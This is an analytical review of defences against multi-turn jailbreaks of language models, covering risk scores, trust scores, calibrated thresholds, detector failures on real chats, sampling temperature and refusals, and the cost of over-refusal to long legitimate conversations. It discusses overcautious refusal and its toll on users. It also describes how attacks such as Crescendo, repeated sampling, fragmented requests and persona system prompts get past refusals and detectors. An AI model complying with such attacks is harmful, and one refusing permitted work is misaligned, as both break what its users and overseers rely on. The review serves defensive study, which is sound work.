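Mishra and colleagues' Conversational Risk Accumulation framework tracks drift, sensitive disclosures and weakening refusals. The disclosure signal gives more weight to confidential details the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place, then multiplies the combined weight by the square of how complete the profile is. If all the details are equally sensitive, half a profile counts for an eighth as much as a full one. The refusal signal covers a window of about six turns. The framework rescales each signal to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. A total of 0.45 triggers a warning.

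This simple sum is poor at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The sum's AUROC was about 0.60 on their first benchmark and 0.52 on a broader one. The best weights they could find for the broader benchmark raised this to 0.78, but the weight on drift was zero and the weight on disclosures was close to zero.

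The disclosure signal can be higher in harmless conversations than in harmful ones. Some of the harmless test conversations discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software finds more names and places in them than in harmful conversations about fictional targets. When refusals hold steady, the formula gives the refusal signal a value of 0.5, which adds 0.10 to the total, yet Mishra and colleagues describe harmless conversations as staying below 0.09. A developer would have to recalibrate the warning level before relying on it.

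Their preferred version replaces the sum with a small neural network that receives the turn number along with the risk signals. To discourage the network from using length as a shortcut, training penalises it when a second component can predict the conversation's length from its internal state. After training on synthetic conversations, the network reached an AUROC of 0.919 on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people. All 972 conversations had three user turns, so length could not have helped. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier, did better on the same conversations, at 0.997.

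Patil's CivicShield uses a trust score from 0 to 4 instead of a risk score. A harmless turn adds a small amount, α, and a suspicious one subtracts a much larger amount, β, multiplied by the turn's severity. A higher score gives the user access to more information, so a long run of harmless turns makes CivicShield *less* strict. For example, if α is 0.1, β is 1 and severity is 1, ten harmless turns raise trust from 2 to 3, and one suspicious turn brings it back to 2.

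This works only if the detector rarely mistakes harmless turns for suspicious ones. An ordinary user's trust rises on average only if the false-alarm rate is below α/(α + β), which is about 9% here. At 10%, trust would fall by an average of 0.01 per turn, and the model would become stricter over long conversations with people who had done nothing wrong.

Patil also derives a limit on how many turns an attack can last before the trust score forces detection, and argues that this limit falls as the ratio of β to α grows. With the values above, a 4% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a suspicious turn, the formula gives about 47 turns. Doubling β reduces this to 44. Halving α also doubles the ratio, but it raises the limit to 88 because the attacker can spend longer building trust. The ratio is therefore a less useful guide to setting α and β than Patil's argument suggests. The formula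 also assumes fixed detection rates, and Patil notes that an attacker who adapts might get around the limit.

In Patil's simulations, average trust ended at 3.89 for harmless conversations, 0.03 for attacks that escalated gradually and 0.28 for attacks that drifted slowly. The system detected every attack of both kinds, but simulated attacks may be easier to detect than real ones. The detection rate was 47% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and 70% on Patil's own scenarios.

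*HRGuard* adds points for signs of manipulation, such as help with isolating someone from their friends, and subtracts points for protective advice or a refusal. If *r* is the score for the current turn, the running total is:

*c*ₜ = max(0, 0.85*c*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ)

The system refuses and ends the conversation if a single turn scores 5 or more, if the total reaches 6, or if it finds one of several serious patterns, such as financial grooming. Turns worth 2 points each would trigger this at turn 4, and turns worth 1 point at turn 15. Because the total decays, turns worth 0.9 points or less would never bring it to 6. This protects both users whose long conversations contain only faint signs of risk and patient attackers.

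The published test can't show how well this balance works, because its conversations had only five turns and most interventions came in the first two. The system triggered about as often using either the single-turn score or the running total alone as it did using both. The full system, which checked both user requests and model replies, cut harmful help to would-be manipulators from 79% to zero according to the main automated judge. But in this test the system had information about which users were manipulators and which were potential victims. When two of the models ran without that information, the system wrongly blocked 5.2% and 7.6% of the victims.

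### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Someone had to choose the thresholds in all these systems. Conf-Guard ends a conversation when its safety score falls to a threshold, and it includes a method for setting that threshold so that attacks succeed no more often than a stated rate.

To set the threshold, a developer collects recorded attacks and marks where the first harmful reply appears in each. If there are *n* recorded attacks and the developer wants to stop a share γ of future ones, Conf-Guard chooses the most lenient threshold that would have stopped at least (*n* + 1)γ of the recorded attacks in time. For example, with 99 recorded attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 90 of the recorded attacks.

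Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of stopping a new attack in time is then at least γ, so the attack success rate is at most 1 − γ. The proof requires the recorded and new attacks to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. It holds even if the safety score is inaccurate, and the turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way.

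The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of recordings and future attacks, so it does not apply to any particular attacker. It may also fail when attackers change their methods. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the target rate held in most cases but not all.

The guarantee also does not limit false refusals. A threshold that ended every conversation before it began would satisfy the guarantee, and the method produces such a threshold when there are too few recorded attacks. A 90% target needs at least nine recordings and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, even stopping every recorded attack would fall short of (*n* + 1)γ.

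How useful the threshold is depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues combined existing classifiers with a measure of how unusual a turn is, based on its distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones. They compared systems at thresholds that halted 5% of harmless conversations. Between 3.4% and 12.5% of automated attacks succeeded, depending on the models used. Of the prompts written by human attackers, 19.8% succeeded when the target model had its normal safety behaviour and 47.2% when the researchers instructed it to be more compliant. A developer who needed a 90% guarantee against those human attacks would have to accept many more false refusals.

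### Do cut-offs carry over to real dialogues?

Even a fixed cut-off that works for single messages can produce more false alarms in long conversations than in short ones, because every turn is another chance for one. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 26% of harmless thirty-turn conversations.

The closest published test applied a cut-off from short synthetic dialogues to real ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that uses a model's gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would need to change to make a particular reply more likely. The detector pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and compares the resulting gradient with the average for known harmful prompts. A close match suggests that the request is harmful.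 To apply this to conversations, they scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

A cut-off chosen using 537 attacks written by people and 183 harmless conversations generated by a model flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations, but 90.9% of 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.76. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, but length can't explain the whole difference. They were also polished and avoided sensitive subjects, while some of the real ones contained role-play or jailbreak templates that users had pasted in.

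On a Llama model, the detector did worse when it scored all the messages together (AUROC 0.74) than when it scored them one at a time (0.81). The gap was wider for conversations with at least seven user messages (0.74 against 0.86). Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal from the few messages that reveal the harmful goal. On a Qwen model, scoring all the messages together worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.59.

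Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the classifier Llama Guard 3. On all four of their automated attack datasets, it missed more attacks when given earlier turns than when not, with false refusals held at 5%. On one dataset, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 28.4% to 59.1%. By contrast, removing the history check from THRD made attacks far more successful. The difference may be that THRD checks specific aspects of how the conversation has developed, whereas the other detectors only receive a longer text.

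Sheta and colleagues recommend "length-aware thresholds", though they did not test any. They propose calibrating the cut-off for different lengths, which needn't make it stricter in longer conversations. If a detector keeps the highest score from many messages, that score will tend to rise with length even when every message is harmless, so the cut-off would have to rise to keep false alarms steady. If the detector scores all the text at once and harmless messages dilute the signal, the cut-off might have to fall.

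For some attacks, no change in the cut-off would help. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and examined 149 conversations in which it succeeded. When the detector scored three messages at a time, its AUROC was 0.31, so real harmless conversations usually scored as more dangerous than the attacks. Lowering the cut-off would have stopped ordinary users before most attackers. The detector saw only the user's messages, which were neutral and formal, while the harmful material appeared in the model's replies.

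### Judging a reply without its conversation

One untested proposal is to have a separate judge, which could be a much smaller model, see only the proposed reply and rate how dangerous it would be to someone with no other context. An attacker might spend twenty turns establishing that the user is a safety inspector or that the characters in a story need realistic instructions. A judge that has read the whole conversation may then accept the same justification as the model it is supposed to check.

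The system would compare this rating with a safety assessment made inside the conversation and track the gap between them. If replies were rated increasingly dangerous out of context but still safe inside the conversation, the context might be misleading the model. This could happen at turn 3 or turn 40, so the signal depends on the context's influence rather than the conversation's length.

Legitimate context can produce the same gap. A reply about lethal doses looks alarming in isolation even if the user is a toxicologist who has spent an hour discussing a poisoning case. Under the proposal, a widening gap therefore triggers a fuller check but is not enough to justify a refusal. An attacker could also evade the judge by asking for fragments that each look harmless out of context. Detecting this requires tracking how the fragments fit together, which the disclosure signal of Mishra and colleagues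 attempts to do.

### What length adds once content is scored

Conversation length improves a refusal decision only if it helps predict harm beyond what the content score already captures. Suppose that, across conversations of all lengths, one in five requests with a score of 0.20 is harmful. If the proportion at turn 30 were one in three, a stricter threshold would make sense there. If it were one in nine, the threshold should be more lenient. A developer would need data from real use to know which adjustment was right.

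Becoming stricter as a conversation lengthens has little time to help against existing attacks. Against an attack of up to seven turns, THRD's first refusal came at turn 1 or 2 in 74% of cases on the Qwen model and 91% on the Llama model. Ma and colleagues warn that their system would have more difficulty with attacks that reveal their purpose more gradually, over much longer conversations. Accounting for length might help more against those attacks, provided that the content scores rose at least a little.

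Conf-Guard suggests a way to test whether a conversation's length adds useful information. Its guarantee holds for any score that the developer chooses without looking at the calibration attacks, so the score could include the turn number. A developer could calibrate one version with the turn number and one without, both to stop 90% of attacks, and then compare how many harmless conversations each one ended. If the version with the turn number ended fewer, length would be adding useful information.

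A system could also use a conversation's length to decide how much checking to do, as THRD does in its late stage, and base the decision to refuse on content. On the graphics card Ma and colleagues used, checking a reply took about two seconds and checking the whole history took 10 to 17. Running such checks more often in long conversations would take more computing time and might delay replies, but a harmless user would still get an answer unless a check found a problem.

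## Does a lower sampling temperature make refusals more reliable?

Lowering the temperature makes refusals more reliable only when a refusal is already the model's most likely reply. The model then samples a harmful answer less often, which matters most against an attacker who can send the same request many times. If the conversation has made a harmful answer more likely than a refusal, lowering the temperature makes the harmful answer even more likely. The measurements come from single requests at fixed temperatures, so applying them to turn 30 of a conversation takes some guesswork.

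### How temperature changes the odds

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the sampling temperature. Dividing the scores by a small *T* widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability, while a large *T* narrows the gaps. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

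In a simplified case, a single token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and there are only two candidates. If *d* is the lead of the refusal token's score over the other token's, the formula becomes:

*P*(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(*d*/*T*))

| Lead of refusal, *d* | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 38% | 27% | 0% |
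| −0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% | 100% |
| −2 | 73% | 88% | 98% | 100% |

If the refusal token's logit is 2 higher than the compliance token's, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of compliance from 12% to 1.8%. If it is 0.5 lower, the same change raises the chance of compliance from 62% to 73%. Temperature strengthens or weakens the existing preference, but it can't change which token is ahead, because that depends on the model and the conversation so far.

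The invented schedule described earlier, which starts at 1.00 and drops by 0.02 a turn, reaches 0.42 at turn 30. If refusal still led by 2 at that point, the chance of compliance would be 0.8%. If the conversation had reduced the lead to 0.84, the chance would be 12%, the same as at turn 1, because *d*/*T* would be the same. If refusal had fallen behind by 0.5, the chance would be 77%, compared with 62% if the temperature had stayed at 1. The schedule can therefore make up for a shrinking lead, but it makes compliance more likely once refusal has fallen behind.

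Real models have more than two options and can refuse in several ways. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 30% chance of starting each of two differently worded refusals. At *T* = 1 it refuses 60% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the chance of a harmful answer rises to 47%, and with greedy decoding it is 100%, because the harmful opening is the most likely single token. This problem is smaller for models that nearly always refuse in the same words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a Qwen model started 87 of its 91 greedy refusals to one set of harmful requests with the same four words.

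Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. This can make a gradual schedule take effect abruptly. In the two-token case with *d* = 2, refusal has an 88% chance at *T* = 1, so top-p with a 90% total keeps the other token. At *T* = 0.90, which the invented schedule reaches at turn 6, the chance of refusal passes 90%. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, it then discards the other token and the model always refuses.

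### Asking the same thing again

As with repeated turns, a small chance of compliance on each independent try becomes a large chance over many tries. With *d* = 2, an attacker who takes 20 samples succeeds 92% of the time at *T* = 1 and 30% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At the lower temperature, the attacker would need about 140 samples to reach 92%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how often a model that refuses a harmful request once will comply when sampled repeatedly. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to Llama 2-7B and sampled 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In a separate test with one reply per request, Llama had complied with none of them. With 100 replies per request, a Qwen model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer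 for half of the requests.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. A check that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 100%, but some of those replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal manual review gave a rate of about 42%, close to the Qwen judge's.

If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.7% per try. In the two-token case, halving the temperature to 0.4 would then reduce the success rate after 100 tries from 50% to about 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues kept the temperature fixed, so they did not test this prediction. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Where refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance, 100 tries would still usually succeed at the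 lower temperature.

Lowering the temperature also helps much less against an attacker who rewords the request. Greedy decoding should give the same reply to the same text, but different text produces different token scores, and the refusal token may no longer have the highest one. Multi-turn attacks change the text at every turn. A lower model temperature also doesn't make the rest of the system predictable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that randomness in a safety checker's verdict can matter more than randomness in the model's answer.

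Timing matters too. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt per turn for ten turns, and refusal leads by 2 each time. The chance of at least one harmful answer would be:

- 72% with the temperature fixed at 1;
- 65% with the invented schedule, which has only reached 0.82 by turn 10;
- 17% with the temperature fixed at 0.5.

The schedule sets the highest temperature at the start of the conversation, so that is when it does the least to prevent an accidental concession. If that concession makes compliance more likely than refusal in later turns, as Simhi and colleagues' results suggest it might, lowering the temperature then will make compliance even more likely. A developer who wanted the benefits of a low temperature would therefore do better to use it from the first turn.

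### Steadier decisions and safer decisions

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how temperature affects refusals, using 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in sampling, which produced 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

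The table shows how often the five replies to a prompt at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Every model's decisions were most consistent at a temperature of zero. On average, the labels disagreed for 7.8% of prompts at *T* = 0 and 19.4% at *T* = 1. But for Qwen 3, nearly all of the increase came between 0 and 0.3, so lowering its temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 or even 0.3 would have made little difference.

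The disagreements at temperature zero arise because small rounding differences on graphics cards can change which token has the highest score, and because the judge sometimes gives identical replies different labels. Llama produced identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 disagreements at zero came entirely from the judge. A temperature of zero therefore doesn't guarantee the same reply to a repeated request.

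A model can be consistent without being safe, since one that complied every time would be perfectly consistent. Gemma made the most consistent decisions overall but had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%, while Qwen 3 was less consistent and refused 92.5% of the time. Many of the inconsistencies were between refusing and giving a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen compared all 20 replies to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but this fell to 11.4% when partial answers were counted as refusals.

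Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, at 3.0%. The average across all temperatures was about 6%, judging from Larsen's other figures. Larsen suggests that models at higher temperatures may have written less coherent replies that failed to help with the request, rather than refusing more reliably. Another possible reason is that, under the softmax formula, a higher temperature makes a model less likely to comply with requests it would otherwise answer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the two-token case a higher temperature never lowers the chance of complying with such a request below 50%, and the fall in compliance was about as large as that limit would allow.

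These results support the claim that a model makes more consistent decisions at a lower temperature, but not that it gives less harmful help. Consistency makes testing easier because a single reply is more likely to reflect the model's usual decision. For Llama, one reply matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at *T* = 0 and 90.3% at *T* = 1.

The unstable prompts were mostly those where the model had no strong preference. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies have the same label. In a closer analysis of Llama, 89.3% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. This fits the formula, in which temperature matters little when one answer is much more likely than the others.

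Larsen also calculated how many tries an attacker would need. Only 454 combinations of prompt and model, 13% of the total, produced at least one fully compliant reply. Among these, the median number of tries expected for a first success was two, so in about half of them the model complied at least half the time. For those prompts, compliance was often already the most common response, so lowering the temperature would do little to prevent it and might make it more likely.

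All of these were direct requests, with no earlier conversation or jailbreak attempt. Larsen notes that larger models might also behave differently.

### When the context has already changed the answer

Even at zero temperature, the surrounding text can make a model more likely to comply. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each jailbreak the same and changed only the system prompt. They compared a default state with five others, each created by a prompt that described a personality, such as anxious or conscientious, and didn't mention safety. The main experiments covered seven open models, three attacks and 50 harmful requests, all at a temperature of zero.

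No request succeeded in any state without a jailbreak. When a jailbreak was used, the system prompt sometimes made a large difference, depending on the combination of model, attack and prompt. An attack called LAA succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 2% of requests in the default state and 58% when the prompt described a conscientious person. With another attack, AutoDAN, the same prompt made no difference to that model, and all six states had success rates of 16% to 18%.

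Park and colleagues then varied the temperature for Llama-2-7B. The results differed by attack:

- Under LAA, the differences between states were widest at zero and narrowed as the temperature rose. In the default state, success rose from 2% at *T* = 0 to 20% at *T* = 1.
- Under AutoDAN, the states were close together at zero and moved apart as the temperature rose.
- Under PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, success stayed between 0% and 18%, with no clear trend.

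In the default state, most of the LAA attack's success at *T* = 1 came from chance, and greedy decoding removed it. With the conscientious prompt, compliance became the most likely reply to more than half of the requests, so greedy decoding couldn't make the model refuse them. A developer who tested only the default state at zero temperature would have found a 2% success rate and missed the failures under the conscientious prompt.

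These differences came from system prompts, not long conversations, and 2% of 50 requests is a single success. But a long conversation, like a system prompt, is text that comes before the request. Some evidence suggests that long conversations shift a model towards compliance. If they do, there is no reason to expect a low temperature to reverse that shift.

### Protecting refusals without cooling every reply

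A system can keep a model's most likely refusal and still sample its other replies at a high temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* does this in four steps:

1. The model starts a reply with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of ways in which that model usually begins a refusal.
3. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new reply to the original prompt at the normal temperature.
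4. If the text continues to match, the model finishes the greedy reply and the user receives that refusal.

The first few tokens usually show whether the reply is a refusal, so the check takes little time. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests that the model did not refuse. Generating a complete greedy reply first would have nearly doubled that time.

The researchers tested seven models on 2,650 prompts at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At 2.0, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and the new method kept 98.3%. The difference was larger when the researchers sampled ten replies per prompt. Depending on the model, ordinary sampling produced at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts the model had refused under greedy decoding. With the new method, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

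A temperature of 2.0 is twice the invented schedule's starting point and twice the highest setting Larsen tested. Models probably lose fewer refusals at ordinary temperatures, so lowering the temperature probably helps less.

Most of the method's failures came from refusals it did not recognise. For Qwen2.5-7B, it missed about 20% of the greedy refusals, often because the model began by deflecting the question or objecting in words that weren't on the list. The software then sampled a new reply as usual, and about four-fifths of these new replies were refusals anyway.

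Like a low temperature, the method can't create a refusal where the most likely reply is compliance. It also keeps refusals of harmless requests. Its advantage is that at least 98.1% of the prompts a model would answer under greedy decoding still went through ordinary sampling, so users kept nearly all the variety of a higher temperature.

This weakens the case for lowering the temperature as a conversation lengthens. That approach changes every later reply to try to protect the few that should be refusals. A greedy check at each turn tests for those refusals directly, and it works the same way at turn 1 as at turn 30. The published test used single prompts, so a developer would still have to check whether the list of refusal openings works in long conversations, where a model may phrase its refusals less formally.

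### Attention temperature is a different control

Some defences lower the attention temperature, which is separate from the sampling temperature. As a model processes text, it calculates how much weight each token should give to the tokens before it. This calculation, called attention, uses a softmax formula, as sampling does. Lowering the attention temperature concentrates the weight on fewer tokens.

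*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) found that when several kinds of jailbreak succeed, the model gives less attention to the harmful part of the prompt. As one attack optimised the text it added after a harmful request, Gemma2-9B's median attention to the request fell from about 80% to about 30% of its level without the added text. The paper's defence, Attention Sharpening, lowers the attention temperature for the user's prompt. The model then gives the prompt the same total attention but distributes it less evenly.

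The defence was tested on jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded against the unprotected models. The table shows how many still worked. As a measure of quality, it also shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the models' ordinary answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Jailbreaks that still worked | Answer quality before | Answer quality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
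| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

On average, the defence stopped about half of the jailbreaks and reduced the quality score by 2.4 points. Hu and colleagues chose a temperature for each model to balance these two effects. Very low temperatures, such as 0.2, stopped more attacks but reduced quality further.

These results aren't evidence for lowering the sampling temperature. In the two-token case, sampling temperature divides *d*, while attention temperature changes how the model processes the prompt and so can change *d*. Attention temperature could therefore turn a likely harmful answer into a refusal, which no sampling temperature can do. In principle, a developer could sharpen attention as a conversation grew, in case the model was giving too little weight to its safety instructions. But Hu and colleagues tested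 single prompts, and sharper attention might focus on the wrong part of a long conversation.

### What a cooler model loses

The main drawback of a low sampling temperature is reduced variety. Suppose a model chooses between three suitable words, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.42, the setting for turn 30 in the invented schedule, the probabilities become 71%, 21% and 8%. The same narrowing happens at every token, so whole replies become more alike.

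*Refusal-Gated Decoding* cites earlier research showing that greedy and low-temperature replies can be bland or repetitive. This would matter to a novelist who asks for another version of a scene at turn 30, or to someone who has rejected ten business names and wants ten more. Low temperature can also affect reasoning. One common technique samples several attempts at a problem and chooses the most frequent answer, which is of little use if the attempts are nearly identical.

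Less variety helps with some tasks. A program that uses a model to sort emails into categories usually needs the most likely label every time. A schedule based on conversation length would lower the temperature for both the novelist and the email sorter.

A lower temperature also makes retrying less effective for ordinary users who are wrongly refused, just as it does for attackers. Suppose refusal leads by 1 logit on a legitimate request. At *T* = 1, a user who tries three times has a 61% chance of getting at least one answer. At *T* = 0.42, the chance is 23%.

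### Which models let developers set the temperature?

Several recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do not let outside developers choose the temperature. Anthropic tells developers using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to leave out temperature, top-p and a related setting, top-k, and says some values of these settings return an error. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies, says Anthropic removed these controls starting with Claude Opus 4.7.

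OpenAI has placed similar limits on its reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user who tried to set the temperature to 0.1 received an error message that the model supported only the default value of 1. A user-made table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts a temperature setting when its reasoning effort is "none". These posts cover the GPT-5 series and older models, so the limits on OpenAI's newest models may differ.

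When a company builds a chatbot on one of these restricted models, only the model's provider could add a temperature schedule. The restriction also stops an attacker from raising the temperature through the same interface. Anyone running their own copy of an open model can set any temperature, so a schedule would protect only the copies that an attacker doesn't control.

The two-token example may also fit reasoning models less well, because they can write hundreds of tokens about a request before starting the visible reply, and sampling affects each one. A chance choice early in the reasoning could change the final decision, even if the reply begins with a near-certain refusal. Larsen tested small models without long conversations, so those measurements can't establish how large that effect would be.

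## What would tighter limits cost people with legitimate long conversations?

Most chatbot conversations end within a few turns, so a rule that became stricter only late in a conversation would rarely affect them. It would hinder the minority of people who use a model for hours at a time, such as programmers, novelists and people who talk to a chatbot for company. No one has published a test of such a rule, so estimates of how much it would hinder them have to combine chat logs, invented examples and tests of other defences.

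### How long do conversations last?

The large public datasets of general chatbot use are either old or self-selected. *WildChat* (2024) contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users let researchers keep their logs in return for free access to ChatGPT. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared publicly, and people may be more likely to share long or impressive ones.

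Records of more specialised use are smaller or older. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on 4,000 conversations with a customer-service agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,265 coding-agent sessions by 43 developers. For companion apps, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) covers a single day on Chai in October 2022, and *PIPPA* (2023) contains role-play with characters on Character.AI.

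The two companion-app sources appear to count each message separately, so the table halves their figures to give turns.

| Source | Use | Median turns | Longest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | General | 1 | 3.7% passed 10 turns |
| Yan and colleagues | General, shared publicly | 1 or 2, depending on the chatbot | Some had hundreds of turns |
| *Screen Before You Serve* | Customer service | 3 | About 5% reached 10 turns |
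| Zhu and colleagues | Coding agents | 1 | About 1% reached 137 turns |
| *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* | Companionship | 5 or fewer | 1.2% passed 250 turns |
| *PIPPA* | Role-play | 5 | The longest had about 5,700 turns |

Averages are a poor guide to these distributions. Yan and colleagues' conversations averaged 4.62 turns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reported an average of 6.9 turns for much of the same collection, largely because it included only conversations in which the user had replied to an answer. On Chai, the longest conversations were so long that the average did not stabilise, no matter how many conversations were counted.

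A rule that affects few sessions can still affect a lot of work. In the coding data, half the sessions had only one user request, and at most a tenth had more than eighteen. But the longest 1% of sessions were so long that at least an eighth of all requests must have come after the eighteenth in their session.

Long conversations may be getting more common. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of eight messages, or about four turns, per conversation in its collection, and describes a shift towards sustained coding, research and planning. A cut-off based on the 2023 logs could therefore affect more people than expected.

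Some long conversations are many short ones held in the same chat. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found conversations of more than 700 messages and suggests that the users had not opened a new chat when they changed the subject. A length-based rule would make the model stricter with these users because they stayed in one chat.

### Who would reach the strict settings?

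Programmers would be among the first to be affected by tighter limits. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions averaged about 13 prompts each. In half of all turns, the developers corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent, or reported that its work had failed. The most common type of user had a stable goal and kept asking for precise changes.

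Careful programmers, like attackers, keep pressing after an unsatisfactory reply, so a detector that treats persistence as suspicious could mistake them for attackers. A false refusal may make this worse, because a user who objects to it may then look more suspicious. Biswas and Lin found that when people were seeking information, refusals were more strongly associated with users disputing the answer than with users asking for evidence.

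Message counts can be misleading for agents, because the software around an agent often sends it reminders and scheduled prompts in the same format as messages from the user. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people had written 74.8% of the messages in this format in Claude Code but only 30.8% in another agent, OpenClaw. When a counter reached 30 in OpenClaw, typically only about nine of those messages would have come from a person.

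Making a model stricter as tokens accumulate would be even harder on coding agents. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the model typically had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text in its context each time it ran. A token schedule designed for ordinary chat would apply its strictest setting to much of this work, even though the user might have made only one request.

The timing of a refusal also matters more for an agent, which may already have changed files or sent messages. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests of harmful tasks, a small share of refusals came after the agent had started work. A length-based rule that interrupted a legitimate task, such as moving a company's records to a new database, could leave the job half done.

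Data on novelists and researchers is harder to find. Tighter limits would affect them differently, because a crime novel or a study of extremism can be both very long and full of alarming words. The companion-app figures suggest that tighter limits would also affect people seeking emotional support.

### How many people would a rule interrupt for each attack?

Even an accurate safeguard will mostly interrupt innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 20,000 conversations pass turn 30 and 100 of them are adversarial. A rule that wrongly interrupts 5% of the other 19,900 affects 995 ordinary conversations. Even if it also interrupts all 100 attacks, about 91% of the conversations it interrupts are innocent. To interrupt no more ordinary conversations than attacks, the rule would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% or less.

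A developer deciding whether to tighten a threshold should compare the additional attacks stopped with the additional innocent users interrupted. If the original threshold stopped 80 attacks and wrongly interrupted 1% of 19,900 ordinary conversations, it interrupted 199 innocent users. If the stricter one stops 90 attacks and interrupts 5%, it interrupts 796 more users to stop ten more attacks, or about 80 users per additional attack.

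The result depends heavily on how many long conversations are adversarial. If 1,000 of the 20,000 were, the same 5% error rate would affect 950 ordinary conversations, and the rule could stop up to 1,000 attacks.

We can't tell from public data which figure is closer. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, classified 2.2 million conversations and labelled about 5% as attempted or successful jailbreaks. They looked for toxic language rather than intent, so an abusive joke could count and a polite request for malware might not. The collection also included tests from two hacking conventions, where participants may have been trying to break the models. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many users are attackers, and it isn't broken down by conversation length.

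### How false refusals add up

If each turn has a 1% chance of a false refusal, independent of the other turns, the chance of at least one false refusal is 26% in a 30-turn conversation and 39% in a 50-turn one.

A length-based rule would raise the rate as the conversation went on. If it started at 1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each turn, it would reach 5.9% at turn 50. The table compares this with the constant rate and also shows the effect of permanent refusal, as in THRD.

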